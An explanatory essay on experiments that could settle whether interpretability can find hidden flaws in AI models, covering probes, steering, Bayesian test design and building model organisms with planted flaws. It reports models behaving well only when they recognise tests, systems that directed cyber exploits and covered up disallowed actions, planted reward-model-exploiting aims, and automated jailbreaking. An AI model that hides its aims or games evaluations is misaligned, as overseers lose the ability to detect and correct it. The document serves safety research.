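# Experiments that could settle disputes between interpretability optimists and skeptics

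## What interpretability optimists and skeptics disagree about

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. Developers create a large language model by running a training procedure over enormous amounts of text, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Because developers don't write the model's rules themselves, they can have a system that summarizes a financial document and still have no specific explanation for why it produced one word rather than another. Mechanistic interpretability, the best-known part of the field, tries to find that explanation by reverse engineering the network. Researchers match small components to steps of an algorithm that a person could follow, then work up to larger parts of the network.

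Interpretability matters to AI safety because a model may have a flaw, such as a readiness to deceive its users, that ordinary testing does not reveal. Optimists expect interpretability to become a dependable way to find and fix such flaws, and skeptics doubt that it will. Both sides can cite experiments, and people on both sides have changed their minds since 2023. The disagreement persists partly because "interpretability works" can mean at least four different things.

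### Reading and changing a network's internals

As a language model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Anyone who has the model's weights can record them. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the simplest use of activations with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher feeds the network many texts about cats and averages the activations to get (0.8, 0, 0.35). That average defines a "cat" direction in a three-dimensional space.

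A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one property of a text from a model's activations. In the toy case, it multiplies a new activation by the cat direction, number by number, and adds up the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores about 0.67, so the text is probably about cats, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08. Real probes work on thousands of numbers and also learn from texts that lack the property, because some neurons are active on nearly every text.

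A probe only helps a researcher who already knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant for the other case. Networks represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share: in the three-neuron network, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Staring at neuron 1 alone gets nobody anywhere. Researchers call this sharing superposition. An SAE is a second trained model that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features:

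activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f is the strength of that feature on the given input. Training pushes most of the f values to zero while keeping the sum close to the original activation. The approximation error is the difference between the two. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes one feature found this way that stood for "genres of music that express discontent". He reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more.

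Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector to its activations. In Anthropic's best-known example, "Golden Gate Claude", researchers turned up Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A successful steering experiment shows that changing information in the activations alters what the model does, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

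Neither technique is enough by itself to identify a mechanism, so researchers look for circuits, which are groups of features that trigger one another in sequence. Amodei writes that when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

All of these are white-box methods, because they read or change a model's activations or weights. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers (its chain of thought). Black-box testing is the established approach. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three forms of it: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour.

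### Four claims that go under one name

The word "works" runs together these claims:

- (a) Researchers can reverse-engineer a network almost completely.
- (b) A model's internals reveal flaws that the best behavioural testing misses.
- (c) Someone who knows the mechanism behind a behaviour can predict or repair it better than someone who does not.
- (d) All this will still hold for models that conceal their aims.

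One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A probe could catch a model lying even if nobody knows how the network computes the lie, which would support (b) but provide little evidence about (a). A team could explain nearly everything in a small network without finding any flaw that a week of testing would have missed. None of the successes so far on cooperative models settles (d).

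### How much of a network needs explaining

In 2023, much of the argument was about claim (a), complete reverse-engineering, and in particular how much of a model's performance an explanation must recover. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023) is an online dialogue in which Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety group Redwood Research, took the skeptical side against Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. By their own rough estimate, the skeptics put the much weaker GPT-3.5 at about 98% on a scale where zero is a crude baseline that predicts words from simple frequency counts and 100% is GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. An explanation that recovers 90% of GPT-4's performance may therefore cover only what weak and fairly harmless models also do, and miss anything dangerous about GPT-4. The skeptics wanted explanations to recover around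 99%.

Nanda was not convinced, because he thought that most of the safety-relevant difference between the two models came from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right, and an explanation might cover those places without covering everything. But he granted that he would be "notably less optimistic" if he came to believe in the 99% requirement, since he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in messy ways.

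Two years later, Nanda's own team, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability group, had dropped near-complete understanding as a goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 1 December 2025) announced the change. The group wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". SAEs leave an approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". When an experimenter disables one component of a network, others partly compensate, which makes it hard to isolate what that component did. Current systems also work through long chains of thought and repeated tool calls, so the algorithm to be explained extends far beyond a single pass through the network. The group called the ambitious goal "one bet among several" rather than impossible. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports a harsher verdict, that the most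 ambitious version of the vision is "probably dead".

Others had never believed in mechanistic interpretability. On 15 May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had "failed to provide insight into AI behavior" and blamed "a flawed foundational assumption". In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts describes a related objection he often hears, that as a system grows more complex, any faithful explanation of it also grows until it is of no use to a person. He replied in August 2025 that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves" and should be easier to study than organisms, which biologists have not given up on. He seems right that experiments are easier on networks, since anyone with the weights can repeat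 them exactly, but this does not show that the resulting explanation will be short enough to read.

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability (AMI), which aims to understand networks fully, still has defenders. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, responded to the pivots in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), writing that "the reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated". Gao points to circuits that are becoming both simpler and more rigorously faithful to the network.

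In October 2026 the defenders got unexpected support. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire claimed that a network's own neurons are far more legible than the field had believed. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles "have one main job". A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. Some people at OpenAI compared the result to the great moments of scientific history, while one observer noted that interpretability researchers, Gao included, were calling it "fine". Mowshowitz took a middle position and warned that the two figures in the headline contrast, 1.7% and 90% of neurons interpretable, were not comparable.

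An objection from the 2023 dialogue applies here almost unchanged. Nanda cited a neuron that fires on French text as evidence of clean structure. The skeptics answered that a model may contain many such neurons, that they cannot all be doing the same thing, and that the label "French" may leave out much of what each one contributes to the network. A neuron with one main job is easier to name than a neuron with six, but claim (a) depends on how much of the network's performance survives when the label replaces the neuron, which has to be measured separately.

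### Whether internals add anything to watching behaviour

Amodei's essay opens with the hope of a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model, which sounds like claim (a). But he commits to a more modest and practical goal, a checkup with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on such an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and for Anthropic he gives 2027 as the date by which "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". This is claim (b), with a good deal of claim (d). He argues that the checkup is needed because testers are looking for deceit, which makes a model's outward behaviour poor evidence. He compares relying on that behaviour to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

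Amodei had little evidence to offer in April 2025. One Anthropic team had planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams had looked for it. More than one team found it, and some of those used interpretability tools productively. Amodei does not say whether the teams that used the tools would have failed without them.

Potts is an optimist about the field, so his concession about safety carries more weight than a skeptic's complaint. He writes, "I still don't have a success story to point to here." His example is the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would first pay for a massive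 amount of adversarial behavioural testing, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

A later case comes close to the success story he was missing. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and behaved well in them. Anthropic's interpretability researchers took the difference in activations between a "you're in a test" prompt and a "you are talking to a real user" prompt, and subtracted that vector while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues present this as a case of using interpretability to repair a broken evaluation, and I see no good way to dismiss it.

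However, steering can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the 8% might be damage. Nanda and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a change reflects awareness of the test and not a side effect of the intervention. The method was also about as crude as white-box methods get. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda stressed that the field's years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed essentially nothing to this result. The case therefore supports claim (b) but neither supports nor undermines claim (a).

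Behavioural testing has also advanced, and it may be informative even when a model can recognize the test, so a white-box tool has to outperform it. OpenAI concedes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that models keep getting better at spotting artificial environments. But it also reports a study in which models that reason a lot about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

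### Whether knowing the mechanism helps

Claim (c), about prediction and repair, has the most mixed record. Google DeepMind's group expected a classifier built from interpretable SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but Nanda and colleagues report that this by and large "seems to have been false". Attempts to remove knowledge from models using SAEs also went poorly. Overall, they think SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about a person or place. Nanda says SAEs do worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

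Potts, by contrast, counts improvements that grew out of analysis. The discovery of induction heads (components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text) led to better designs for another family of language models, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved image models. These are real gains in building networks, but they do not show that diagnosing a particular bad behaviour works better than ordinary further training against it, and nobody ran that comparison in the cases he names. Gao makes a more relevant case for understanding, arguing that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on when several hypotheses are hard to tell apart.

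In 2023 the skeptics said they would be impressed by strong, non-trivial predictions. For instance, researchers might use an explanation of refusals to predict that a model will refuse certain innocent-looking requests, and then find that it does. The skeptics also wanted researchers to check whether they could have learned the same thing "by just playing with the model". Nanda and colleagues now endorse the same type of test. In one of their examples, if a single direction in the activations controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

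### Models that hide their aims

The fears behind the debate concern claim (d), where the evidence is weakest. The 2023 skeptics argued that if an explanation leaves out much of the network, the omitted part could contain the scheming, and that if an explanation covered everything, it would be an enormous program, in which pieces that each look harmless might combine into a scheme nobody foresaw. They thought that even if the field went well, its evidence was unlikely to shift the odds against hidden scheming by more than a factor of ten. Nanda shared some of this pessimism. He thought that listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one would need something like a 99.9% standard.

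The skeptics thought interpretability was more likely to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it is honest. If a model is scheming, interpretability might help researchers construct an input that makes it act on the scheme, and one such demonstration would be strong evidence. The phrase "MRI for AI" covers both tasks, although they are very different.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. That had changed by 3 December 2026, when Jack Lindsey described the work of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He mentions AI systems, including Claude, that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing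 out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes white-box monitoring more valuable if it works, but it is not evidence that such monitoring works. People can easily confuse the two points when arguing about funding or policy.

### How the positions have shifted

The Google DeepMind group spent most of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, as Hendrycks and Hiscott note, it announced that it was giving them lower priority. Nanda and colleagues have since criticized the metric they had been using, which was how closely an SAE reproduces activations for a given number of active features. They could not say how much a somewhat lower error mattered.

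They now start from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and pick a "proxy task" on a present-day model that gives a clear pass or fail. They try the simplest methods first. They still allow open-ended exploration, but for about two weeks at a time, after which they look for an objective task that can confirm what they think they found. They want ambitious reverse-engineering judged the same way, by how much it helps with tasks and not by approximation error.

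*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drew two different criticisms in the comments under the post. One reader objected that nobody can plan a breakthrough by its expected uses, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have done under such a rule. Another, evidently Hendrycks, thanked Nanda for pivoting in public and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction for partly different reasons. Lindsey describes the team's historical focus as "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, its priorities have "shifted substantially" toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These priorities are monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. The Google DeepMind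 post describes disappointment with ambitious work, while Lindsey starts from the company's needs, because it has incidents to investigate and trusts written reasoning less than it did. The 2027 target in Amodei's essay falls within the 6-to-18-month window.

There has also been a smaller movement toward optimism. The skeptics' opening statement in 2023 already counted early SAE results as a positive update. Cammarata had left the field pessimistic, according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. Its author, who wrote in 2024 that networks might never be perfectly explainable, now sees "some cause for optimism", while acknowledging that Cammarata may be wrong about the result or its meaning.

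Optimists and skeptics now agree more on method than they used to. The skeptics of 2023 asked for tests on useful tasks and fair comparisons with other methods, and Google DeepMind's group now asks for much the same. Researchers still have to run those comparisons, and different experiments test different claims.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded audit | Plants a flaw in a model and compares investigators who have white-box tools with investigators who do not | (b), and (d) if the model also hides the flaw |
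| Advance prediction | Records a forecast made from internals before anyone sees the behaviour | (c), the half about prediction |
| Repair contest | Pits a fix based on a diagnosis against ordinary retraining | (c), the half about repair |
| Substitution | Puts the explanation in the network's place and measures how much performance survives | (a) |

No experiment tests claim (d) directly. The closest is an audit of a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, in this case one that it conceals. The 2023 skeptics doubted that such an audit could be fair. If the builders are limited to simple training methods, the planted scheming may be much easier to find than natural scheming. But if they can use any method, they can optimize against the tools being tested and break tools that would have caught a real schemer.

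## Agreeing in advance how far each result should move each side

Either side can dismiss a result it dislikes by arguing that a planted flaw isn't a fair test. That objection may be right, but if it can still be raised after the experiment, the result won't change many minds. The two sides therefore have to agree beforehand on what counts as a success and how much a success or failure should change each side's views.

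### Writing a claim that can fail

No experiment could contradict the claim that interpretability will help catch dangerous models. Amodei's target, that by 2027 interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", is better because it has a date. But "reliably" and "most" are vague, and nobody can count all of a real model's problems to check whether interpretability detected most of them. The target also doesn't compare interpretability with other methods, so if behavioural testing found the same problems with less effort, optimists and skeptics could both say they had been right.

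A testable claim needs a threshold, a comparison and a date. One example is that by 31 December 2027, auditors with white-box tools will find at least 30% of the planted flaws that the best black-box audit misses. The 30% is arbitrary, but bargaining over it can show two people where they disagree. They may both expect the tools to find at least 10% and both doubt that the tools will find 80%. They should then set the threshold between those figures, because a result they both expect can't settle their disagreement.

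They also have to agree on some things that look like details until the result comes in:

- How much time and computing power each team gets. If the white-box team works twice as long, its extra finds may come from the extra hours.
- Who judges whether a team has found a flaw. A report that the model "sometimes flatters people" may or may not match a planted habit of hiding bad news from investors.
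- How many guesses a team may submit, since a list of fifty suspicions will probably include the right one.
- What happens if the black-box audit misses almost nothing. With only two missed flaws, the white-box team can score 0%, 50% or 100% and nothing else. The parties might agree to call the test void if there are fewer than ten.

The sentence about 30% describes a test result, but optimists and skeptics mostly care whether claim (b) also holds for flaws that nobody planted. The result is evidence about that wider claim, and they still need a way to decide how strong that evidence is.

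### The odds rule

Bayes' theorem gives the rule. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior odds are their odds on a claim before the test, and their posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

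Suppose an optimist gives the wider claim a probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and a skeptic gives it 20% (1 to 4). They agree in advance that the white-box team is five times as likely to pass if the claim is true as if it is false, and one-fifth as likely to fail. If the team passes, the optimist's odds rise to 20 to 1 (about 95%) and the skeptic's to 5 to 4 (about 56%). If the team fails, the optimist's odds fall to 4 to 5 (about 44%) and the skeptic's to 1 to 20 (about 5%).

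| Result | Likelihood ratio | Optimist, starting at 80% | Skeptic, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on a fairly strong test | 5 | 95% | 56% |
| Failure on the same test | 1/5 | 44% | 5% |
| Pass on a weak test | 2 | 89% | 33% |
| Failure on the weak test | 0.46 | 65% | 10% |
| Pass strong enough to take the skeptic to 80% | 16 | 98% | 80% |

A ratio of 5 is a good result for one experiment, but it leaves the skeptic close to undecided. The skeptic would need a ratio of 16 to reach the optimist's starting point. Their odds differ by that same factor before and after any result they interpret in the same way, so their probabilities converge only as accumulating evidence pushes both towards 100% or zero. Two independent passes with a ratio of 5 each would take the skeptic to about 86% and the optimist to 99%.

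The rule also exposes inconsistent forecasts. Suppose a test passes with probability 5/6 if the claim is true and 1/6 if it is false, giving likelihood ratios of 5 for a pass and 1/5 for a fail. The optimist, who starts at 80%, should expect a pass 70% of the time, and the skeptic, who starts at 20%, should expect one 30% of the time. If each averages their two possible final beliefs, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is, they get the belief they started with. So a skeptic who is at 20% but sees an even chance that a test will take them to 80% has made a mistake, because that outcome alone adds 40% to the average. The chance can be at most 25%, since a quarter of 80% is 20%.

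### Weak tests and excuses

The weak test in the table passes with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.35 if it is false. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.35 = 2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. A skeptic who starts at 20% can't reasonably move above 33% after a pass, even if the audit is dramatic to watch.

The chance that a false claim passes a test limits how strongly a pass can support the claim. If that chance is one in ten, the likelihood ratio of a pass can't exceed 10, even if a true claim is certain to pass. To reach 16, the parties need a test that a false claim passes at most about 6% of the time. Raising the pass mark lowers that rate, but it also makes a failure less informative, because true claims fail more often.

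A pass should move each side further when the test includes more flaws. Suppose the tools have a 45% chance of finding each flaw that the black-box team missed if the wider claim is true, and a 15% chance if it is false. With ten such flaws and a pass mark of three, the team using the tools passes about 90% of the time if the claim is true and 18% if it is false, so a pass is about 5 times as likely if the claim is true. With twenty flaws and a pass mark of six, the figures are about 94% and 7%, and the ratio rises to about 14. These figures assume that the flaws are independent, so ten variants of the same training trick should count as closer to one flaw than to ten.

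The calculation should also include the excuses each side will want to make if it loses. Optimists will want to say that the tools were immature. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the tools won't be ready in time. If the claim is true, and tools pass 90% of the time when they are ready and 10% when they aren't, the overall chance of passing is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Skeptics will want to say that the planted flaws were artificial. Suppose there is a 25% chance that these flaws leave unnaturally clear traces in the activations. Tools that would miss natural flaws might pass 80% of the time if the traces are that clear and 20% otherwise, so their overall chance of passing is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

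These numbers are the same as the weak test's. Without the two excuses, the same audit would have had a ratio of 4.5 for a pass and 1/8 for a failure. The excuses are legitimate, but allowing for them has already reduced the test's strength by more than half, so nobody should use them again to dismiss the result.

Writing the numbers down first also lets the parties judge whether the test is worth running. A skeptic who sees a 60% chance of unnaturally clear traces would put the probability of a pass at 0.56 even if the claim is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. A pass would then move that skeptic from 20% to about 24%. It is much better to learn this before the three-month audit, while the builders can still change how they plant the flaws. The parties can also guard against the optimist's excuse by requiring the tools to find an easy practice flaw first and postponing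 the test if they fail.

These numbers can't be trusted if they are chosen after the result is in, because people who have just seen a failure find it easy to believe that they always expected one. Researchers in other fields deal with this by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their design, predictions and planned analysis before they have the data. The same arithmetic and precaution apply to advance predictions, repair contests and substitution scores.

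### What happened when consciousness researchers tried it

In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents design the test together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this as a way for investigators with clashing models to resolve scientific conflicts by jointly testing their competing predictions. The Cogitate consortium ran a large adversarial collaboration on two theories of consciousness.

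Integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and its proponents place consciousness mainly in the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) holds that consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information across many areas, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and leading proponents of both theories co-wrote it. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Nature*.

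The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and recorded their brain activity. They used three methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients with epilepsy. The two camps had agreed on three predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and which predictions mattered most to each theory. Neutral teams collected and analysed all the data without the theorists' involvement. For two of the three methods, the teams tuned their analysis on data from a third of the participants and then ran it on data from the other two thirds.

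One prediction concerned how the brain keeps an image in consciousness. IIT's proponents expected activity in the back of the cortex to last as long as the image did. GNWT's proponents expected a short burst in the prefrontal cortex when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back tracked the image's duration, but that was enough for IIT's prediction to pass. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts. Ferrante and colleagues could rule out that their methods were too insensitive to detect them, because the same analysis found the pattern at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

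IIT did worse on connectivity. Its proponents had predicted sustained synchronization within the back of the cortex, but the agreed measure did not show it. The excuse is harder to dismiss here, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. GNWT's connectivity prediction also failed on the agreed measure, but it did better on another measure in an exploratory analysis. Without preregistration, readers could not have known which measure the camps had chosen in advance.

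The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that GNWT's proponents have since published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a further test in mice and non-human primates.

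Both camps now have specific results to explain, so it would be too harsh to call this a failure. But in the preregistration, they agreed on what would count against each theory without writing down how probable each result was if the theory was true or false, so nobody could calculate how far a proponent should move. Ferrante and colleagues themselves say the field urgently needs a formal, quantitative way to combine such evidence.

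*(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* also calls the predictions "quite peripheral" to the theories, because they concern particular neural activity and depend on many further assumptions. A theorist can give up the assumption about the prefrontal cortex and keep the rest of the theory. Interpretability has the same problem, since an optimist can abandon sparse autoencoders after a bad result and still believe that another tool will work. The parties should therefore say beforehand whether they are testing a particular tool or white-box methods in general, and treat one tool's failure as weaker evidence against white-box methods in general than against that tool.

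### Measuring what would change each camp's mind

Unlike the consciousness researchers, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of a dispute how far specified events would change their views. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. Most of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions.

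The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking in moderated video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median member of the concerned group put in 31. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but hardly anyone had been persuaded. The skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave the policy response to AI as their reason.

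The more useful part of the study for designing experiments is its search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. Participants and organizers proposed about 250, most of them about whether an event would happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the participant's forecast of catastrophe if it did not. They then scored each question on "value of information", which is how much the answer is expected to change one person's belief, and "value of discrimination", which is how much closer the answer is expected to bring two people who disagree.

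These are some of the median forecasts of catastrophe:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens / if not | Skeptics: if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI has dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Highly respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters as a group change their views on AI risk | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
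| AI causes two incidents with large and growing numbers of deaths | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages more than 4% a year | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Learning AI's effect on economic growth, which people often argue about, would not have moved the median person in either group. A change of mind among alignment researchers would have mattered a great deal to one group and not at all to the other. The row about deadly incidents is the strangest, because such incidents would make the skeptics more worried and the concerned group less worried. On an earlier version of that question, when participants were told to spend only about ten minutes on it, the concerned group forecast 37% if the incidents happened, so its forecast seems to depend heavily on the wording or the time spent.

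Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the camps may interpret an event differently because they picture different versions of it. When asked to imagine an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture one that defies powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture a harmless case that only technically fits the description. The same could easily happen with "the white-box team found the flaw". An interpretability skeptic may picture a flaw that had leaked into the model's ordinary answers, while an optimist may picture one that the model was carefully hiding.

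The question about dangerous abilities was the best one for bringing the camps together, and its answer would be expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of opponents. That is discouraging, but the dispute about interpretability should be easier to settle. A skeptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.10% needs a likelihood ratio of more than 300 to reach 25%, while the interpretability skeptic at 20% needs 16 to reach 80%. Researchers can also repeat an audit next month with new models, whereas a catastrophe by 2100 is a distant, one-off event.

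A good search for cruxes can produce much more informative questions. Researchers on *Conditional trees*, another of the institute's projects, interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to generate questions. Those due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, though only eight forecasters supplied the estimates. Anyone with money for one interpretability experiment could do something similar on a small scale by asking a few people on each side to fill in a row of the table for each proposed design.

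### A goal without a pass mark

Anthropic came close to setting itself a test of this kind. In February 2026 it published a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal, due on 1 October 2026, covered the alignment assessments that Anthropic carries out before releasing a new model, which examine how Claude tends to behave. Anthropic said that the assessments would use findings from interpretability and that it would validate its methods on intentionally misaligned models. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the full wording, which includes the aim that interpretability should produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone".

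So the goal had a date and a comparison but no threshold. Anthropic did not say how many misaligned models it would test, how many it would need to catch, or how much signal would be meaningful. It expressed "high confidence" in the parts that didn't involve interpretability and "moderate confidence" in the parts that did, but gave no probabilities.

On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, featured evidence from it. It had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, "though not as extensively as we had intended when drafting this goal". Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but a reader can't tell how far the testing fell short. The system cards show how often Anthropic used interpretability tools, but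 not what it would have missed without them.

Anthropic made that comparison for a different part of the same goal. It tried a new process for checking its training data, found that this "surfaced nothing beyond what our existing review processes were already catching", and stopped running it routinely. One sentence reporting the same comparison for interpretability, whatever the result, would have been more useful to both sides than the rest of the update.

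Another goal on the roadmap shows the value of a firmer comparison. Anthropic had said it would build an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. The method was supposed to match or exceed all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In October the company reported results for 24 pairings of a question with a safeguard. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. Anthropic could then declare the goal met by "the test we set". Outsiders can at least see what Anthropic compared and by how much its system won, although this was not a full preregistration, because the original goal did not mention the 24 pairings and the company graded itself.

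Suppose the alignment goal had said that by 1 October the assessment, using interpretability tools, would identify at least eight of ten misaligned models built by a separate team, including at least two that it misses without those tools. Anthropic would then have had to report a score or say that it had tested only some of the ten. Optimists and skeptics could have assigned a probability to each score in February, then updated their views on the reported result in October.

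The retirement itself should change neither side's view much. A company might retire such a goal because the tools had worked less well than hoped, or because its staff were busy with something more urgent. If the announcement had a 50% chance of happening if interpretability adds little and a 40% chance if it adds a lot, the likelihood ratio is 0.8. The optimist's credence that interpretability adds a lot then falls from 80% to 76%, and the skeptic's from 20% to 17%.

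A pass mark would not have forced Anthropic to do the work. The company says its roadmaps may change, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the entries are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic might also have set the mark low enough to be sure of passing, or found by October that the models it had planned to use were out of date. But skeptics could have objected to a low mark in February, while there was still time to raise it.

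## Building target models with a hidden flaw

In a blinded audit, a red team builds AI models with hidden flaws, called target models, and a blue team looks for the flaws without knowing what they are. Finding the flaws means little if they leave unnaturally clear traces, so the audit's value depends heavily on how the red team plants them.

### Choosing a flaw and planting it

A planted flaw usually has a trigger (the situation that brings it out) and a reaction (what the model then does). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used three harmless flaws: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Even these caused measurement problems. The automated judge agreed with the correct labels about 99% of the time on cakes and submarines but only 89% on Italian food, because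 a preference is a matter of degree. One of the models already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts before it was trained to have the flaw.

Harmless flaws are easy to score, but they aren't the kind people worry about. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted flaws that a real medical model might pick up by accident, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden aim. They copied a model that Anthropic had built for an audit by four human teams earlier that year, and released the copy and its training data. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person. The copy aims to get a higher score by exploiting 52 supposed biases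 of reward models, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong.

The red team can plant a flaw by training the model on demonstrations or documents. Demonstrations are conversations in which the assistant shows the flawed behaviour, and the model learns to reproduce them. Documents are invented news articles, advertisements or reports that describe the behaviour or take a false fact for granted. The red team hopes that the behaviour will follow from the information in them. Red teams also use direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model two answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

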